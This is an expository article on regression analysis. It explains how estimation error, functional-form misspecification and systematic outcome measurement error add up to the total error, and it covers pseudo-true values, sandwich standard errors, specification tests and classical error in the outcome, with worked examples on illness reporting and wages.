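# Outcome measurement error and functional-form misspecification in econometrics

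## What a regression estimates and where it can go wrong

Regression is a statistical method for describing how the average of one variable changes with other variables. Economists use it to relate wages to schooling or crime to police spending, and much of machine learning uses the same idea. Two faults can make a regression misleading. *Functional-form misspecification* means that the equation has the wrong shape, as when an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relationship. *Outcome measurement error* means that the variable the equation explains differs from the quantity the analyst cares about, as when a survey records the income people report rather than the income they received. A more flexible equation, with enough data to fit it, corrects the first fault but not the second.

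### Conditional expectations and least squares

A regression uses a set of variables, the *regressors* X, to explain or predict another variable, the *outcome* Y. Machine-learning researchers call the regressors features or inputs.

Wages make a convenient example. *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, a chapter of Bruce Hansen's textbook *Econometrics*, takes 50,742 full-time American workers from a survey of March 2009 and works out the average logarithm of their hourly wage. (Economists like logarithms here because a difference of 0.10 between two logarithms is roughly a 10% difference between the wages themselves.) Across all the workers the average is 2.95. Among men it is 3.05, among women 2.81, and among white men with twelve years of schooling 2.84. These last three figures are *conditional expectations*: average outcomes among people who share the same values of the regressors.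 In symbols,

m(x) = E[Y | X = x],

where E stands for an average over the whole population and the vertical bar means "among those with".

Any outcome Y with a finite average has a conditional expectation m(X), which is the average of Y at each value of X. Writing Y = m(X) + e therefore requires no further assumption, and the leftover e averages zero at every value of X by construction. The function m has no causal meaning by itself. For example, the gap between 3.05 for men and 2.81 for women describes how their wages differ but does not explain why.

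What makes m important is that it is the best possible prediction of Y from X, if "best" means the smallest average squared error. Take any other prediction rule g(X). Its average squared error splits in two:

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[e²] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²].

The first term is the spread of individual outcomes around their group's average, and no rule based on X alone can reduce it. The second term is zero only when g equals m. So anyone who picks a prediction rule by squared error is in effect trying to approximate m.

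In practice, m is unknown. With one regressor and plenty of data, an analyst could average the outcome at each value of X, but with twenty regressors most combinations of values appear once or never. Analysts therefore usually choose a set of allowed equations, such as all straight lines a + bX, and use *least squares* to pick the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between observed and predicted outcomes in the sample.

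The allowed set may not contain m. In Hansen's data, the best straight line for white men's log wages is 1.5 + 0.11 × years of schooling, or about 11% more pay for each extra year. The line fits well from nine years of schooling upwards but predicts too little below that. If the analyst lets the line bend at nine years, the return is about 2% a year before the bend and 12% after it, and the fit is much better. *Conditional Expectation and Projection* also proves that the line that best predicts Y is the one closest to m, again in average squared distance. A straight-line regression therefore estimates the straight line nearest to m, even where m is not straight.

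### Bias, variance and consistency

An *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample into a number or a curve. Statisticians judge an estimator by imagining many samples from the same population. *Bias* is the difference between the average estimate across those samples and the true value. *Variance* is how widely the estimates scatter around their average. An estimator is *consistent* if it gets arbitrarily close to its target as the sample grows.

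The sample mean is the simplest case. *Least Squares Regression*, a later chapter of Hansen's textbook, shows that the average of n independent observations is unbiased and has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single observation, so quadrupling the sample halves the typical error. The chapter also shows that least squares is unbiased, provided that m is a line of the kind the analyst fits.

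If m is not a straight line, most of the large-sample theory still holds, but the fitted line converges on the best line rather than on m. The lecture notes *Linear Regression Notes 3* derive this result without assuming that m is straight. Econometricians call the best line's coefficients pseudo-true values. Calling the estimator "consistent" here means only that it converges on these values, which may not be the ones the analyst wanted to estimate.

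### Two outcomes instead of one

Now suppose there are two outcomes instead of one. The *target outcome*, Y*, is the quantity the analyst wants to explain or predict. The *recorded outcome*, Y, is the variable in the data that stands in for it. Their conditional expectations, m*(x) and m(x), are the averages of Y* and Y among units with X = x.

Often Y* is missing altogether, and the variable used in its place is a *proxy*. Schennach (2021), in *Measurement systems*, gives ability and personal income as examples of quantities that economic models need but data sets lack, because they are private or hard to measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists cases from courts and hospitals, including re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, where Black and white defendants face different arrest rates, and the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for health. Medicine may be an especially bad case. Mullainathan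 and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that health data characteristically contain error in both the outcome and the regressors, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing mistakes. Whether a proxy suits its concept at all is a hard question of construct validity, but the algebra requires only that m and m* may differ.

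Write f for the best function in the allowed set, meaning the one closest to m in the population, and f̂ for the function that the analyst fits to an actual sample. The analyst has f̂ and wants m*. Adding and subtracting f and m gives

f̂(x) − m*(x) = [f̂(x) − f(x)] + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − m*(x)].

This identity holds at every x and for any data because it is only arithmetic. The first bracket is the *estimation error*, which arises because the analyst has a sample and not the population. The second is the *form error*, the difference between the best allowed equation and the true average of the recorded outcome. The third is the *systematic outcome error*, the difference between that average and the average of the outcome the analyst wanted to measure.

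More data shrink the estimation error but do not affect the other two. A richer set of equations shrinks the form error but tends to increase the estimation error, because a more flexible equation leaves more to estimate from the same sample. It does not change m − m*, because neither m nor m* depends on which equations the analyst allows. Only better measurement of the outcome, or outside knowledge of how the measurement errs, can shrink that part. Better measurement may also reduce the estimation error if it makes the recorded outcome less noisy.

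In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how algorithms generalise from examples, the first two parts are called estimation error and approximation error. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026), a paper on reusing a trained classifier for a new task, gives the standard definitions and adds that unlimited data cannot reduce the approximation error. The two errors resemble variance and bias but are not identical to them, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out. Variance measures how far a fitted function is from the average of the functions that other samples would have produced, whereas estimation error measures how far it is from the best function in the set.

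Learning theory usually has no third part, because it takes the recorded outcome as the thing to predict. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, are unusually explicit about this. They note that the inputs may not determine the label, either because people sorting e-mail into spam and not-spam sometimes make mistakes or because classes overlap, as when a person 1.80 metres tall could be a man or a woman. They argue that the reason does not matter for learning, which depends only on the probability of each label given the inputs. That is correct if the goal is to predict the next label from the same source. But the reason matters if the goal is to predict whether a message is really spam, because a sorter's mistakes can push m away from m*, while overlap between the classes is already part of m*.

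The closest published decomposition to the three-part identity is in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024), which splits the error of a single prediction into parts due to the model, measurement of the outcome, measurement of the regressors, and pure randomness. Its outcome part compares a model trained on the true outcome with one trained on the observed outcome, so its size depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the measurement, unlike m − m*, which is defined in the population and is the same for every algorithm. Yan and Rahal conclude that a poor prediction does not show that an outcome is unpredictable, because better measurement might still improve the prediction. This holds for either version of the outcome part.

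### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many weeks a year people are ill on average, given the number of chronic conditions they have, X. X is 0, 1 or 2, and a third of the population has each value. The true averages m* are 0, 1 and 4 weeks. The researcher has only a questionnaire, and people forget a fifth of the time they spent ill, so the recorded averages m are 0, 0.8 and 3.2 weeks.

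The researcher first fits a straight line. With a sample large enough to make the estimation error negligible, least squares gives −0.27 + 1.6X.

| Conditions (X) | True average (m*) | Recorded average (m) | Best line (f) | Form error (f − m) | Systematic outcome error (m − m*) | Total (f − m*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
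| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.93 | −0.27 | −0.80 | −1.07 |

The average of the squared totals in the last column is 0.44. Ten times as many questionnaires would not change it.

In a small sample there would also be estimation error. If the fitted line were −0.1 + 1.5X, it would predict 2.9 weeks for people with two conditions, when the true value is 4. Of that −1.1 week error, about −0.03 is estimation error, −0.27 is form error, and −0.80, nearly three quarters of the total, is systematic outcome error from the questionnaire.

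Next the researcher allows a squared term, a + bX + cX². The best equation in this larger set is 0.8X², which passes through all three recorded averages. The form error is now zero everywhere, and the average squared miss falls from 0.44 to about 0.227. A cubic term or a neural network would not reduce it further, because the equation already matches the recorded averages exactly. The remaining error comes from the fifth of the illness that people forgot. A researcher who knew that fraction could remove the error completely by multiplying every prediction by 1.25, but would have to learn the fraction from a source other than the questionnaire.

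### Why the squared parts do not add up

At each value of X the parts add exactly. Their squares do not. For the straight line, the average squared form error is 0.142 and the average squared systematic outcome error is 0.227, which makes 0.369 and not 0.440. The missing 0.071 is a cross term:

E[(f − m*)²] = E[(f − m)²] + E[(m − m*)²] + 2E[(f − m)(m − m*)].

The cross term is positive here mainly because both the line and the reports are too low for people with two conditions. The squared term in the equation therefore removed both the 0.142 and the 0.071, which is more than the form error alone.

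The cross term would be zero if the outcome error m − m* were a straight line in X, because least squares leaves a form error that is uncorrelated with every such line. The squares would then add up. This would happen, for example, if everyone under-reported by the same half week. In the example the outcome error is 0, −0.2 and −0.8, which is a curve.

The cross term can also be negative, in which case a richer equation can move the estimates further from the truth. Suppose the true averages are instead 0, 1 and 2 weeks, but people with two conditions exaggerate, so the recorded averages are 0, 1 and 4. The best straight line then has a mean squared error of 1.11 relative to the true averages. Adding the squared term makes the equation fit the records perfectly but raises that error to 1.33. The straight line is more accurate because it cannot fully match the exaggerated average. This case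 is artificial, but it shows that a closer fit to the recorded outcome does not always bring the estimates closer to the truth.

Two more cross terms appear when the sample is small enough for estimation error to matter. The first, between estimation error and form error, is harmless for ordinary regression. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) shows that it is exactly zero when the allowed functions form a linear space, as all straight lines do. This is because f is already the best function in the set, so a small step from f towards f̂, or away from it, cannot improve the fit. The second, between estimation error and systematic outcome error, can be nonzero in any given sample, but it shrinks as the sample grows. Yan and Rahal include covariances of the same kind in their decomposition.

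### Omitted variables and mismeasured regressors

The identity takes the regressors as given, but the analyst may have left out one that matters. *Conditional Expectation and Projection* gives the standard example, a regression of wages on schooling that omits ability. If able people stay in school longer and also earn more at any level of schooling, the coefficient on schooling includes part of the effect of ability. The excess equals the coefficient that ability would have had, multiplied by the slope of ability on schooling. The coefficient on schooling could therefore be positive even if schooling had no effect on wages. The omission doesn't prevent the regression from estimating m, the average wage at each level of schooling, but a question about the effect of schooling requires a different conditional expectation.

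Or the analyst may have the right regressor, badly measured. Econometrics textbooks draw a sharp contrast between this and a badly measured outcome, and Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, sets it out. Let the true relation be Y = βZ + ε, and suppose that the data contain not Z but X = Z + η, where the error η is unrelated to Z and to ε. In a large sample, the least-squares slope of Y on X approaches

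β × var(Z) / (var(Z) + var(η)).

The fraction is below one, so the slope shrinks towards zero, which is called *attenuation*. People with very high recorded values of X tend to have positive errors, so their true Z is less extreme than their X, and their Y is less extreme too. The slope loses a quarter of its size if the error has a third of the variance of the true regressor, and a third of its size if the error has half the variance. Those are realistic magnitudes. Hausman cites a review by the economist David Card of estimates of the return to schooling, in which the downward bias is often between 25% and 33%. Hausman says that estimates usually come out smaller than expected, and that at MIT he called this the "Iron Law of Econometrics".

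When the error is in the outcome instead, the analyst measures the regressor perfectly but records Y = Y* + w, where w averages zero and is unrelated to the true outcome, the regressor and the disturbance ε. Then Y = βX + (ε + w). The slope is still β, but the disturbance is noisier, so the estimate is less precise and the equation explains a smaller share of the variation in the outcome. If both sides contain errors of this kind, unrelated to each other, the slope shrinks by the same fraction as it does with error in the regressor alone, and the error in the outcome only makes the estimate less precise.

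In the identity, m equals m* when the outcome error averages zero at every value of X. The third bracket is then zero, and the noise becomes part of the estimation error, which a larger sample can reduce. The textbook view that error in the outcome is the lesser worry rests entirely on this result. Hausman himself makes exceptions to that view in his survey, including regressions with yes-or-no outcomes.

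The view depends on w being unrelated to X. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proves that when the error in a proxy is correlated with the regressors, the resulting prediction errors are too, so some kinds of people get systematically worse predictions than others. The illness questionnaire has this kind of error, because people with no chronic conditions had nothing to forget, while people with two forgot most of a week. A line fitted to the true averages would have a slope of 2 weeks per condition. The line fitted to the reports has a slope of 1.6, a fifth less, even though the researcher counted everyone's conditions correctly.

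## The wrong functional form

Suppose for now that the data record the outcome perfectly, so m and m* are the same function. If m is curved, an analyst who fits a straight line still estimates only the line closest to m, and that line depends on the distribution of X in the population.

### The best straight line

With one regressor, the best line a + bX is the one that minimises

E[(m(X) − a − bX)²] = Σ p(x) (m(x) − a − bx)²,

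where p(x) is the share of the population with X = x. (For a continuous regressor, an integral replaces the sum.) Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two conditions:

E[m(X) − a − bX] = 0 and E[X(m(X) − a − bX)] = 0.

The first condition gives a = E[m(X)] − bE[X]. Substituting this into the second gives

b = cov(X, m(X)) / var(X).

Because the noise Y − m(X) is uncorrelated with X, cov(X, Y) equals cov(X, m(X)). Least squares can therefore find the line closest to m without observing m(X).

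The two conditions mean that the gap between m and the best line averages zero and is uncorrelated with X, but the gap can still be large. *Conditional Expectation and Projection* gives the example Y = X + X², where X is standard normal and there is no noise. The best line is 1 + X, and the gap is X² − 1, which is uncorrelated with X even though X determines it completely. Least squares produces residuals that are uncorrelated with the regressors in every sample, so this lack of correlation is not evidence that the equation has the right functional form.

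The shares p(x) act as weights, and they matter a good deal. Take m(x) = x² and three populations, each with three equally common values of X:

| Values of X | Values of m(X) | Best line |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 + 0X |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 4 | −0.33 + 2X |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 9 | −3.33 + 4X |

The curve is the same in all three populations, but the slope is 0, 2 or 4. For this curve, the slope is twice the average of X whenever X is spread symmetrically around its average.

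*Conditional Expectation and Projection* has a less extreme case with two groups. Both follow the curve m(x) = 2x − x²/6, but X averages 2 in the first group and 4 in the second. The best-fitting lines have slopes of 1.33 and 0.67. A researcher who fitted a line to each group would conclude that X matters twice as much in the first, even though people with the same X have the same expected outcome in both groups. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, describe how this might happen in a study of men's and women's pay. If income rises with education along the same curve for both sexes, but women and men have different levels of education, straight lines fitted to each sex will show different returns to education.

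None of this happens if m is straight, because the closest line is then m itself, whatever the weights. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations I* that whenever m is not straight, some pair of populations has different best lines. They also point out that a curve can look straight over a narrow range of X. A line that fits well in one study may therefore fit badly in another that covers a wider range.

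### Pseudo-true values

Economists fit many models by *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. The classical theory of the method assumes that the true distribution of the data is one the model allows. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the econometrician Halbert White showed that when this assumption fails, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, a pseudo-true value like the coefficients of the best line. The standard significance tests are no longer valid, but White supplied replacements.

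The limit has a simple interpretation. Let f be the true density of the data and g a density that the model allows. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly g approximates f. As the lecture notes *Model Selection* (2019) show, it splits into two parts:

KL(f, g) = ∫ f(y) log[f(y)/g(y)] dy = ∫ f(y) log f(y) dy − E[log g(Y)].

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when g equals f. Its first part does not depend on the model, and its second part is minus the average log-likelihood. Maximising the likelihood in a very large sample therefore amounts to choosing the g with the smallest divergence from f. If the model is a straight line with normally distributed errors of constant variance, log g is a constant minus a multiple of (Y − a − bX)². Maximum likelihood is then the same as least squares, and the pseudo-true line is the best line derived above.

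The closest model can be right about one feature of the data and wrong about another. Suppose half of a population never visits a doctor and the other half goes four times a year. An analyst fits a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts with a single parameter λ. Up to a constant, its average log-likelihood is E[Y] log λ − λ, which is greatest at λ = E[Y] = 2. The pseudo-true value therefore gives the correct average number of visits. But a Poisson distribution with an average of 2 implies that 13.5% of people never go, when in fact 50% never do.

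### Robust standard errors

A *standard error* is an estimate of how much a coefficient would vary from sample to sample. Write δ = Y − a − bX for the distance of an outcome from the best line. For a regression with one regressor, the textbook formula for the variance of the slope, which is the square of its standard error, is

var(δ) / (n var(X)).

The formula is correct if the typical size of δ is the same at every X. Without that assumption, the large-sample variance is

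E[(X − E[X])² δ²] / (n var(X)²).

With several regressors, the part of the second formula containing δ² sits between two copies of the same matrix, so econometricians call the result a *sandwich* estimator. To compute it, the analyst replaces the population averages with sample averages and δ with the observed residuals. The formula only needs an average over many squared residuals, so it can use them even though each one is a poor estimate of the variance at its value of X.

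White's best-known paper on the subject, from 1980, recommended the sandwich formula for data that are noisier at some values of X than at others. Buja and colleagues draw attention to his less widely read paper of the same year, *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, which showed that the formula also works when the line is wrong. Since δ is the noise plus the gap between m and the line, the average of δ² at any X is the noise variance plus the squared gap, and the formula allows for both.

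When the functional form is wrong, estimates vary from sample to sample even if there is no noise. Suppose Y is exactly X², X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and we fit a straight line. A small sample containing only 0s and 1s gives a slope of 1, while a sample of 1s and 2s gives a slope of 3. In large samples the variance of the slope is 1/(6n), but the textbook formula gives 1/(3n), so the standard error is about 41% too large. If X instead has a normal distribution with variance 1, the correct variance is 10/n and the textbook formula gives 2/n, so the standard error is less than half what it should be. The textbook formula overstates the uncertainty when the line fits worst near the middle of the data and understates it when the line fits worst at the extremes. Buja and colleagues think understatement is more common in practice, because most curves bend away from a line at the ends.

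Buja and colleagues regressed the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on the tracts' income, demographics and building use. The coefficient on the percentage of industrial property was 0.905. Its textbook standard error was 0.321, so the coefficient was 2.8 times its standard error, well above the usual significance threshold of about 2. With the sandwich standard error of 0.592, the ratio fell to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich standard error was smaller than the textbook one, 0.108 instead of 0.187. The discrepancies nearly disappeared when Buja and colleagues replaced each regressor by its rank, which removes extreme values. This suggests that extreme values contributed to them, although using ranks also changes what the coefficients mean.

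Sandwich standard errors need a fairly large sample, and they are less precise than textbook standard errors if the model is correct. They are also very sensitive to outliers, because they depend on fourth powers of the data, while the textbook formula uses only squares.

A sandwich formula changes only the standard error. In the example with X equal to 0, 1 or 2, the slope is still 2, although Y rises by 1 between the first two values of X and by 3 between the last two. In the example of doctor's visits, the formula would correctly describe the uncertainty about the average, but the model would still imply that 13.5% of people never go.

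### What the coefficient means

The statistician David Freedman thought this limitation left robust standard errors with little use. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, Freedman argued that if a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so robust ones add little. If the model is badly wrong, Freedman saw no reason to care about "the variance of an estimator for the wrong parameter".

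The reply is that the best line was the target all along. White's results permit this reading, and Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made it popular among economists with their textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (2009), which presents regression as an approximation to the conditional expectation. Buja and colleagues accept that the approximation view has a price. If m is curved, a coefficient is no longer the average difference in Y between units that differ by one in X and are alike in every other regressor. They offer another interpretation. Take every pair of units, draw the line through the two points, and average the slopes, weighting each pair by its squared distance in X. The result is exactly the least-squares slope. For the curve x² at 0, 1 and 2, the three slopes are 1, 3 and 2, with weights of 1, 1 and 4, and their weighted average is (1 + 3 + 8)/6 = 2. (With several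 regressors, the same holds after removing from X and Y whatever the other regressors explain linearly.)

In the wage data of *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, average log wages are 0.20 lower for Black men than for other men and 0.10 lower for Black women than for other women. An equation that includes race and sex but not their interaction gives a single, average racial gap of 0.15. This is a fair summary for the workforce as a whole, but it understates the gap among men and overstates it among women. The estimate would also change if the proportion of women among Black workers changed, even if nobody's pay did.

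Berk and colleagues give several reasons for sometimes leaving a misspecified equation alone. Analysts who keep adjusting an equation until the residuals look right invalidate their later significance tests, because those tests assume the analyst chose the equation before seeing the data. A theory may require a particular equation, or the units may have a natural meaning that a transformation would destroy. The predictors that would improve the fit may also be missing from the data.

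These are good reasons for using an approximation, but the objection remains that a coefficient which changes with the population does not estimate a fixed quantity. Berk and colleagues themselves illustrate this problem using trials of a subsidy for higher education in two places. If education raises income along the same curve in both places, but people in one start with more education, the trials will find different effects of the same subsidy. Someone combining the results might then look for a difference in how education raises income in the two places, when there is none.

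The objection seems right about comparisons between populations and about forecasts for a population where X has shifted. It is weaker against a description of one population. With a single regressor, for instance, if m rises everywhere, every pairwise slope of m is positive, so the best line slopes upwards whatever the weights. An analyst who needs a comparable number can fix the weights by estimating the curve and averaging its slope over the same stated distribution of X in every group. In the example with slopes of 1.33 and 0.67, the slope of the common curve at x is 2 − x/3. Its average over any distribution of X with a mean of 3 is 1 for both groups.

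Even within one study, the analyst has to choose between two sets of weights. In *Robust Inference for Misspecified Models Conditional on Covariates*, Abadie, Imbens and Zheng (2011) distinguish the line closest to m across the population from the line closest to m at the sample's values of X. The least-squares line is the natural estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs because the analyst knows only the sample's values of X. When Y is exactly X², the least-squares line equals the best line for the sample but still varies from sample to sample around the best line for the population.

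Abadie and colleagues argue that the choice between the population line and the sample line depends on the question. For a random sample from a large population, the population line is usually the natural target. If the data cover all fifty American states, treating the number of coastal states as random makes little sense, and the sample line is more appropriate. For a survey relating lottery winners' later earnings to the size of their prizes, they see no strong reason to weight by the population of prizes rather than by the prizes in the sample.

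White's standard errors are generally too large for the sample line because they include variation in X. Abadie and colleagues estimate the smaller variance by matching each unit with the unit whose regressors are most similar. The gap between m and the line is nearly the same for both units, so subtracting one residual from the other removes most of it and leaves mainly noise.

Buja and colleagues take the stronger position that theories with fixed regressors cannot account for misspecification correctly. This is true if the target is the population line, but not in general, because the method of Abadie and colleagues allows valid inference about the sample line with the regressors held fixed. The two groups disagree mostly about what to estimate. In later work, Abadie, Athey and Imbens argue that correct inference requires stating precisely the population, the parameter and how the sample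 arose. Regression tables with robust standard errors often leave the population and the parameter implicit.

### Testing the shape

The simplest test for curvature is to add squares and products of the regressors to the equation and see whether their coefficients differ from zero. With ten regressors there are 55 such terms, which is a lot to estimate. The RESET test (regression specification error test), which James Ramsey proposed in 1969, needs far fewer. Yu, in *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, sets out the procedure:

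1. Fit the original equation by least squares and compute the predicted outcome ŷ for each unit.
2. Compute ŷ², and perhaps ŷ³ and ŷ⁴.
3. Fit the equation again with these powers as extra regressors.
4. Test whether the coefficients on the powers are all zero. In a large sample, if the original equation is correct, the test statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each power. At the 5% level the analyst rejects the equation if the statistic exceeds 3.84 with one power, or 7.81 with three.

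The test works because ŷ is a weighted sum of the regressors, so ŷ² contains all their squares and products. Suppose m is the curve x² and X takes the values 0, 1 and 2. In a large sample, the first step gives ŷ = 2X − 0.33. With ŷ² added, the equation matches the curve exactly, and the coefficient on ŷ² is 0.25. If m were a straight line, that coefficient would be zero.

RESET tries only one combination of the 55 terms, so it can miss curves that this combination does not capture. Suppose Y depends linearly on X₁ and on X₂², where X₂ is symmetric around zero and independent of X₁. The fitted equation gives X₂ a coefficient near zero, so ŷ² contains almost nothing of X₂², and the test will rarely detect the curve however large the sample. Yu notes that RESET is most powerful when m is a smooth function of a single weighted sum of the regressors.

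White proposed another test, which compares the ordinary estimates with weighted ones and rejects the equation when they differ by too much. Giving some units more weight usually changes the fitted line if m is curved, but should change it only by chance if m is straight. The choice of weights matters, because some weights barely move the line even when m is curved. In the X² example, doubling the weight on units with X = 2 moves the slope only from 2 to 2.09. White suggested putting the weight where the line appears to fit worst.

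These tests have something in common. If the equation is correct, its error u averages zero at every X and is therefore uncorrelated with every function of X. Each test checks a few functions, and some other function could always be the one that matters. Herman Bierens found a way to check enough of them to detect any departure. Consider the exponential functions e^(tX), one for each number t. Bierens proved that if the equation is wrong and X is bounded, u is correlated with e^(tX) for almost every value of t. (If X is unbounded, the analyst first transforms it to a bounded scale.)

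To carry out the test, the analyst fits the equation, multiplies each unit's residual by e^(tX), and averages the products over the sample. In the running example the errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, and the average is

(1 − 2e^t + e^(2t)) / 9 = (e^t − 1)² / 9,

which is positive for every t except zero. The analyst repeats the calculation over a range of t, squares the averages, and adds them up. A sum well above what chance would produce is evidence against the equation. The distribution of the sum under a correct equation depends on the data, so analysts usually find the critical value by simulation.

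Other tests with the same property estimate the average residual at each X directly. John Xu Zheng's method multiplies together the residuals of units with similar X. If the line is correct, the products average about zero. Where the line is too low, neighbouring residuals tend to be positive, and where it is too high, they tend to be negative, so the products are positive on average in both cases. Bradley and McClelland, in *An Improved Nonparametric Test for Misspecification of Functional Form*, first smooth the residuals into a curve and then test whether the residuals are correlated with it. A practical advantage of their method is that the curve shows where the equation fails.

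Statisticians call such tests *consistent*, meaning that the probability of detecting any given departure approaches one as the sample grows. In samples of ordinary size they may have little power, especially with many regressors, because few units then have similar regressor values. Buja and colleagues also cite a result by Enno Mammen that in equations with many regressors, the residuals tend to look the way the model assumes, whatever the true errors look like. Because all these tests use the recorded outcome, they compare the equation with m, not m*.

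### Flexible estimation

If a straight line fails the test, an analyst can fit a curve instead. *Conditional Expectation and Projection* first fits a line to the log wages of white men with twelve years of schooling, using years of experience as the predictor. The line has a slope of 0.011, and its predictions are too high for young and old workers and too low for everyone else. Adding a squared term gives 2.3 + 0.046 × experience − 0.0007 × experience², so predicted wages rise by almost 5% a year at first and peak at about 33 years of experience. The quadratic fits much better, but its shape is still a guess.

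*Series* estimators avoid committing to one functional form by adding terms as the sample grows. The terms may be higher powers of X or the segments of a *spline*, a chain of short curves joined end to end. With enough terms, the equation can approximate any continuous m over a bounded range as closely as the analyst likes. But each term adds variance. If the noise has variance σ² at every X, the average variance of the fitted values is Kσ²/n, where K is the number of coefficients. The number of terms must therefore grow, but more slowly than the sample.

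In the illness example, the best straight line had an average squared form error of 0.142. Suppose individual reports vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, so that σ² is 9. Adding a squared term removes the form error but adds 9/n to the variance, so the fitted curve is closer to m than the straight line, on average, only if the sample exceeds about 63 people.

The analyst knows neither the form error nor the noise and must estimate the trade-off. One method is the Akaike information criterion, which Yu describes as picking the equation with the smallest value of log(s²) + 2K/n, where s² is the average squared residual. In a sample of 1,000, an extra coefficient must reduce s² by about 0.2% to be worth including. If one of the candidate equations is exactly right, an analyst using the criterion tends to include too many terms. Yu adds that if no finite equation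 is exact, the sensible aim is the best approximation that the sample can support.

*Kernel* estimators estimate m at a point x by averaging the outcomes of units whose regressors lie within roughly a distance h of x. A small h keeps the bias low because the averaged units have regressors close to x, but it raises the variance because there are fewer units to average. For a smooth m and p regressors, the bias is roughly proportional to h² and the variance to 1/(nh^p). With the best choice of h, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(4+p)). Halving the error takes four times as much data for a correctly specified line, but about 6 times as much for a kernel estimator with one regressor and 128 times as much with ten.

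Machine-learning methods can do better than this if m has a simpler structure than the number of regressors suggests. A random forest also averages the outcomes of similar units, but the data determine which regressors define similarity. A neural network resembles a series estimator whose terms are estimated from the data. Neither method removes form error automatically. A network of fixed size is still a restricted set of equations, and the form error vanishes only if the network can grow with the sample and the training procedure finds a good fit.

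Even then, the noise around m, the choice of regressors and the difference between m and m* do not change. Analysts usually decide how flexible a method should be by *cross-validation*, which fits the method to part of the data and measures how well it predicts the rest. In the illness example, cross-validation in a large sample would correctly favour the curve over the line. It would not detect that people forgot a fifth of their illness, because the people in the held-out data filled in the same questionnaire.

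## Error in a numerical outcome

Suppose now that the equation has the right shape but the outcome contains error. Let

Y* = α + βX + ε,

where ε averages zero at every X, and, as before, let the data contain Y = Y* + w, where w is the measurement error.

### Why classical error does not bias the slope

The least-squares slope in a sample is

b = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)Yᵢ / Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²,

where X̄ is the sample average of X. Replacing Yᵢ with α + βXᵢ + εᵢ + wᵢ gives

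b = β + Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)(εᵢ + wᵢ) / Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)².

The intercept α drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero. Now hold the values of X fixed and imagine many samples. If ε and w both average zero at every X, the last fraction averages zero too, so b is unbiased. In a large sample its variance is

(var(ε) + var(w)) / (n var(X)).

Without measurement error, the numerator of the slope's variance would be var(ε) alone. If the variance of the measurement error, var(w), is half of var(ε), the slope's variance is 1.5 times as large and its standard error is 22% larger. Restoring the original precision takes 50% more data, such as 1,500 people instead of 1,000. Without the extra data, an estimate that would have been 2.2 times its standard error is only 1.8 times its standard error, and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

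The residuals already contain the measurement error w, so the usual standard errors account for it even if the analyst knows nothing about it.

The slope is unbiased as long as w has the same average at every X. That average need not be zero, because a constant error changes only the intercept. The variance formula also requires w to be uncorrelated with ε. If people leave a lucky bonus out of their reported pay, w and ε are negatively correlated, but the slope is still unbiased and may be more precise. The formula assumes that the errors have the same spread at every X, though sandwich standard errors don't require this. It also assumes that errors are independent across people, which would be false if an interviewer rounded everybody's answers up.

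The error must also be additive on the scale the analyst uses. Suppose two workers earn £1,000 and £4,000 a month, and each is equally likely to report £200 too much or £200 too little. Their errors average zero in pounds, but in logarithms the first worker's reports are too low by 0.020 on average and the second's by 0.001. The error in log earnings is therefore related to true earnings, and probably to schooling. The distortion is small here, but it increases quickly as the errors grow relative to earnings.

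Finally, the proof relies on the average of Y* + w being the average of Y* plus the average of w. Most other features of a distribution do not add up in this way. Yes-or-no outcomes are a separate exception, because a true yes can only be misrecorded as a no.

### Quantile regression

Classical error in the outcome biases quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen percentile of the outcome changes with X. Economists use quantile regression to ask, for example, whether education raises high wages more than low ones.

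Suppose the hourly wages of non-graduates are normally distributed with an average of £15 and a standard deviation of £3, while graduates' wages have an average of £21 and a standard deviation of £6. If wages are recorded with classical error that has a standard deviation of £4, the standard deviations of recorded wages are √(9 + 16) = £5.00 for non-graduates and √(36 + 16) = £7.21 for graduates.

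| Percentile | True gap between graduates and non-graduates | Gap in recorded wages |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | £2.16 | £3.17 |
| 50th | £6.00 | £6.00 |
| 90th | £9.84 | £8.83 |

The noise widens both groups' wage distributions, but it widens the narrower one more. This shrinks the gap at the 90th percentile and increases the gap at the 10th, so the effect of a degree looks more uniform than it is. If the two groups' wages were equally spread out, the noise would move their percentiles by the same amount and the gaps would be correct.

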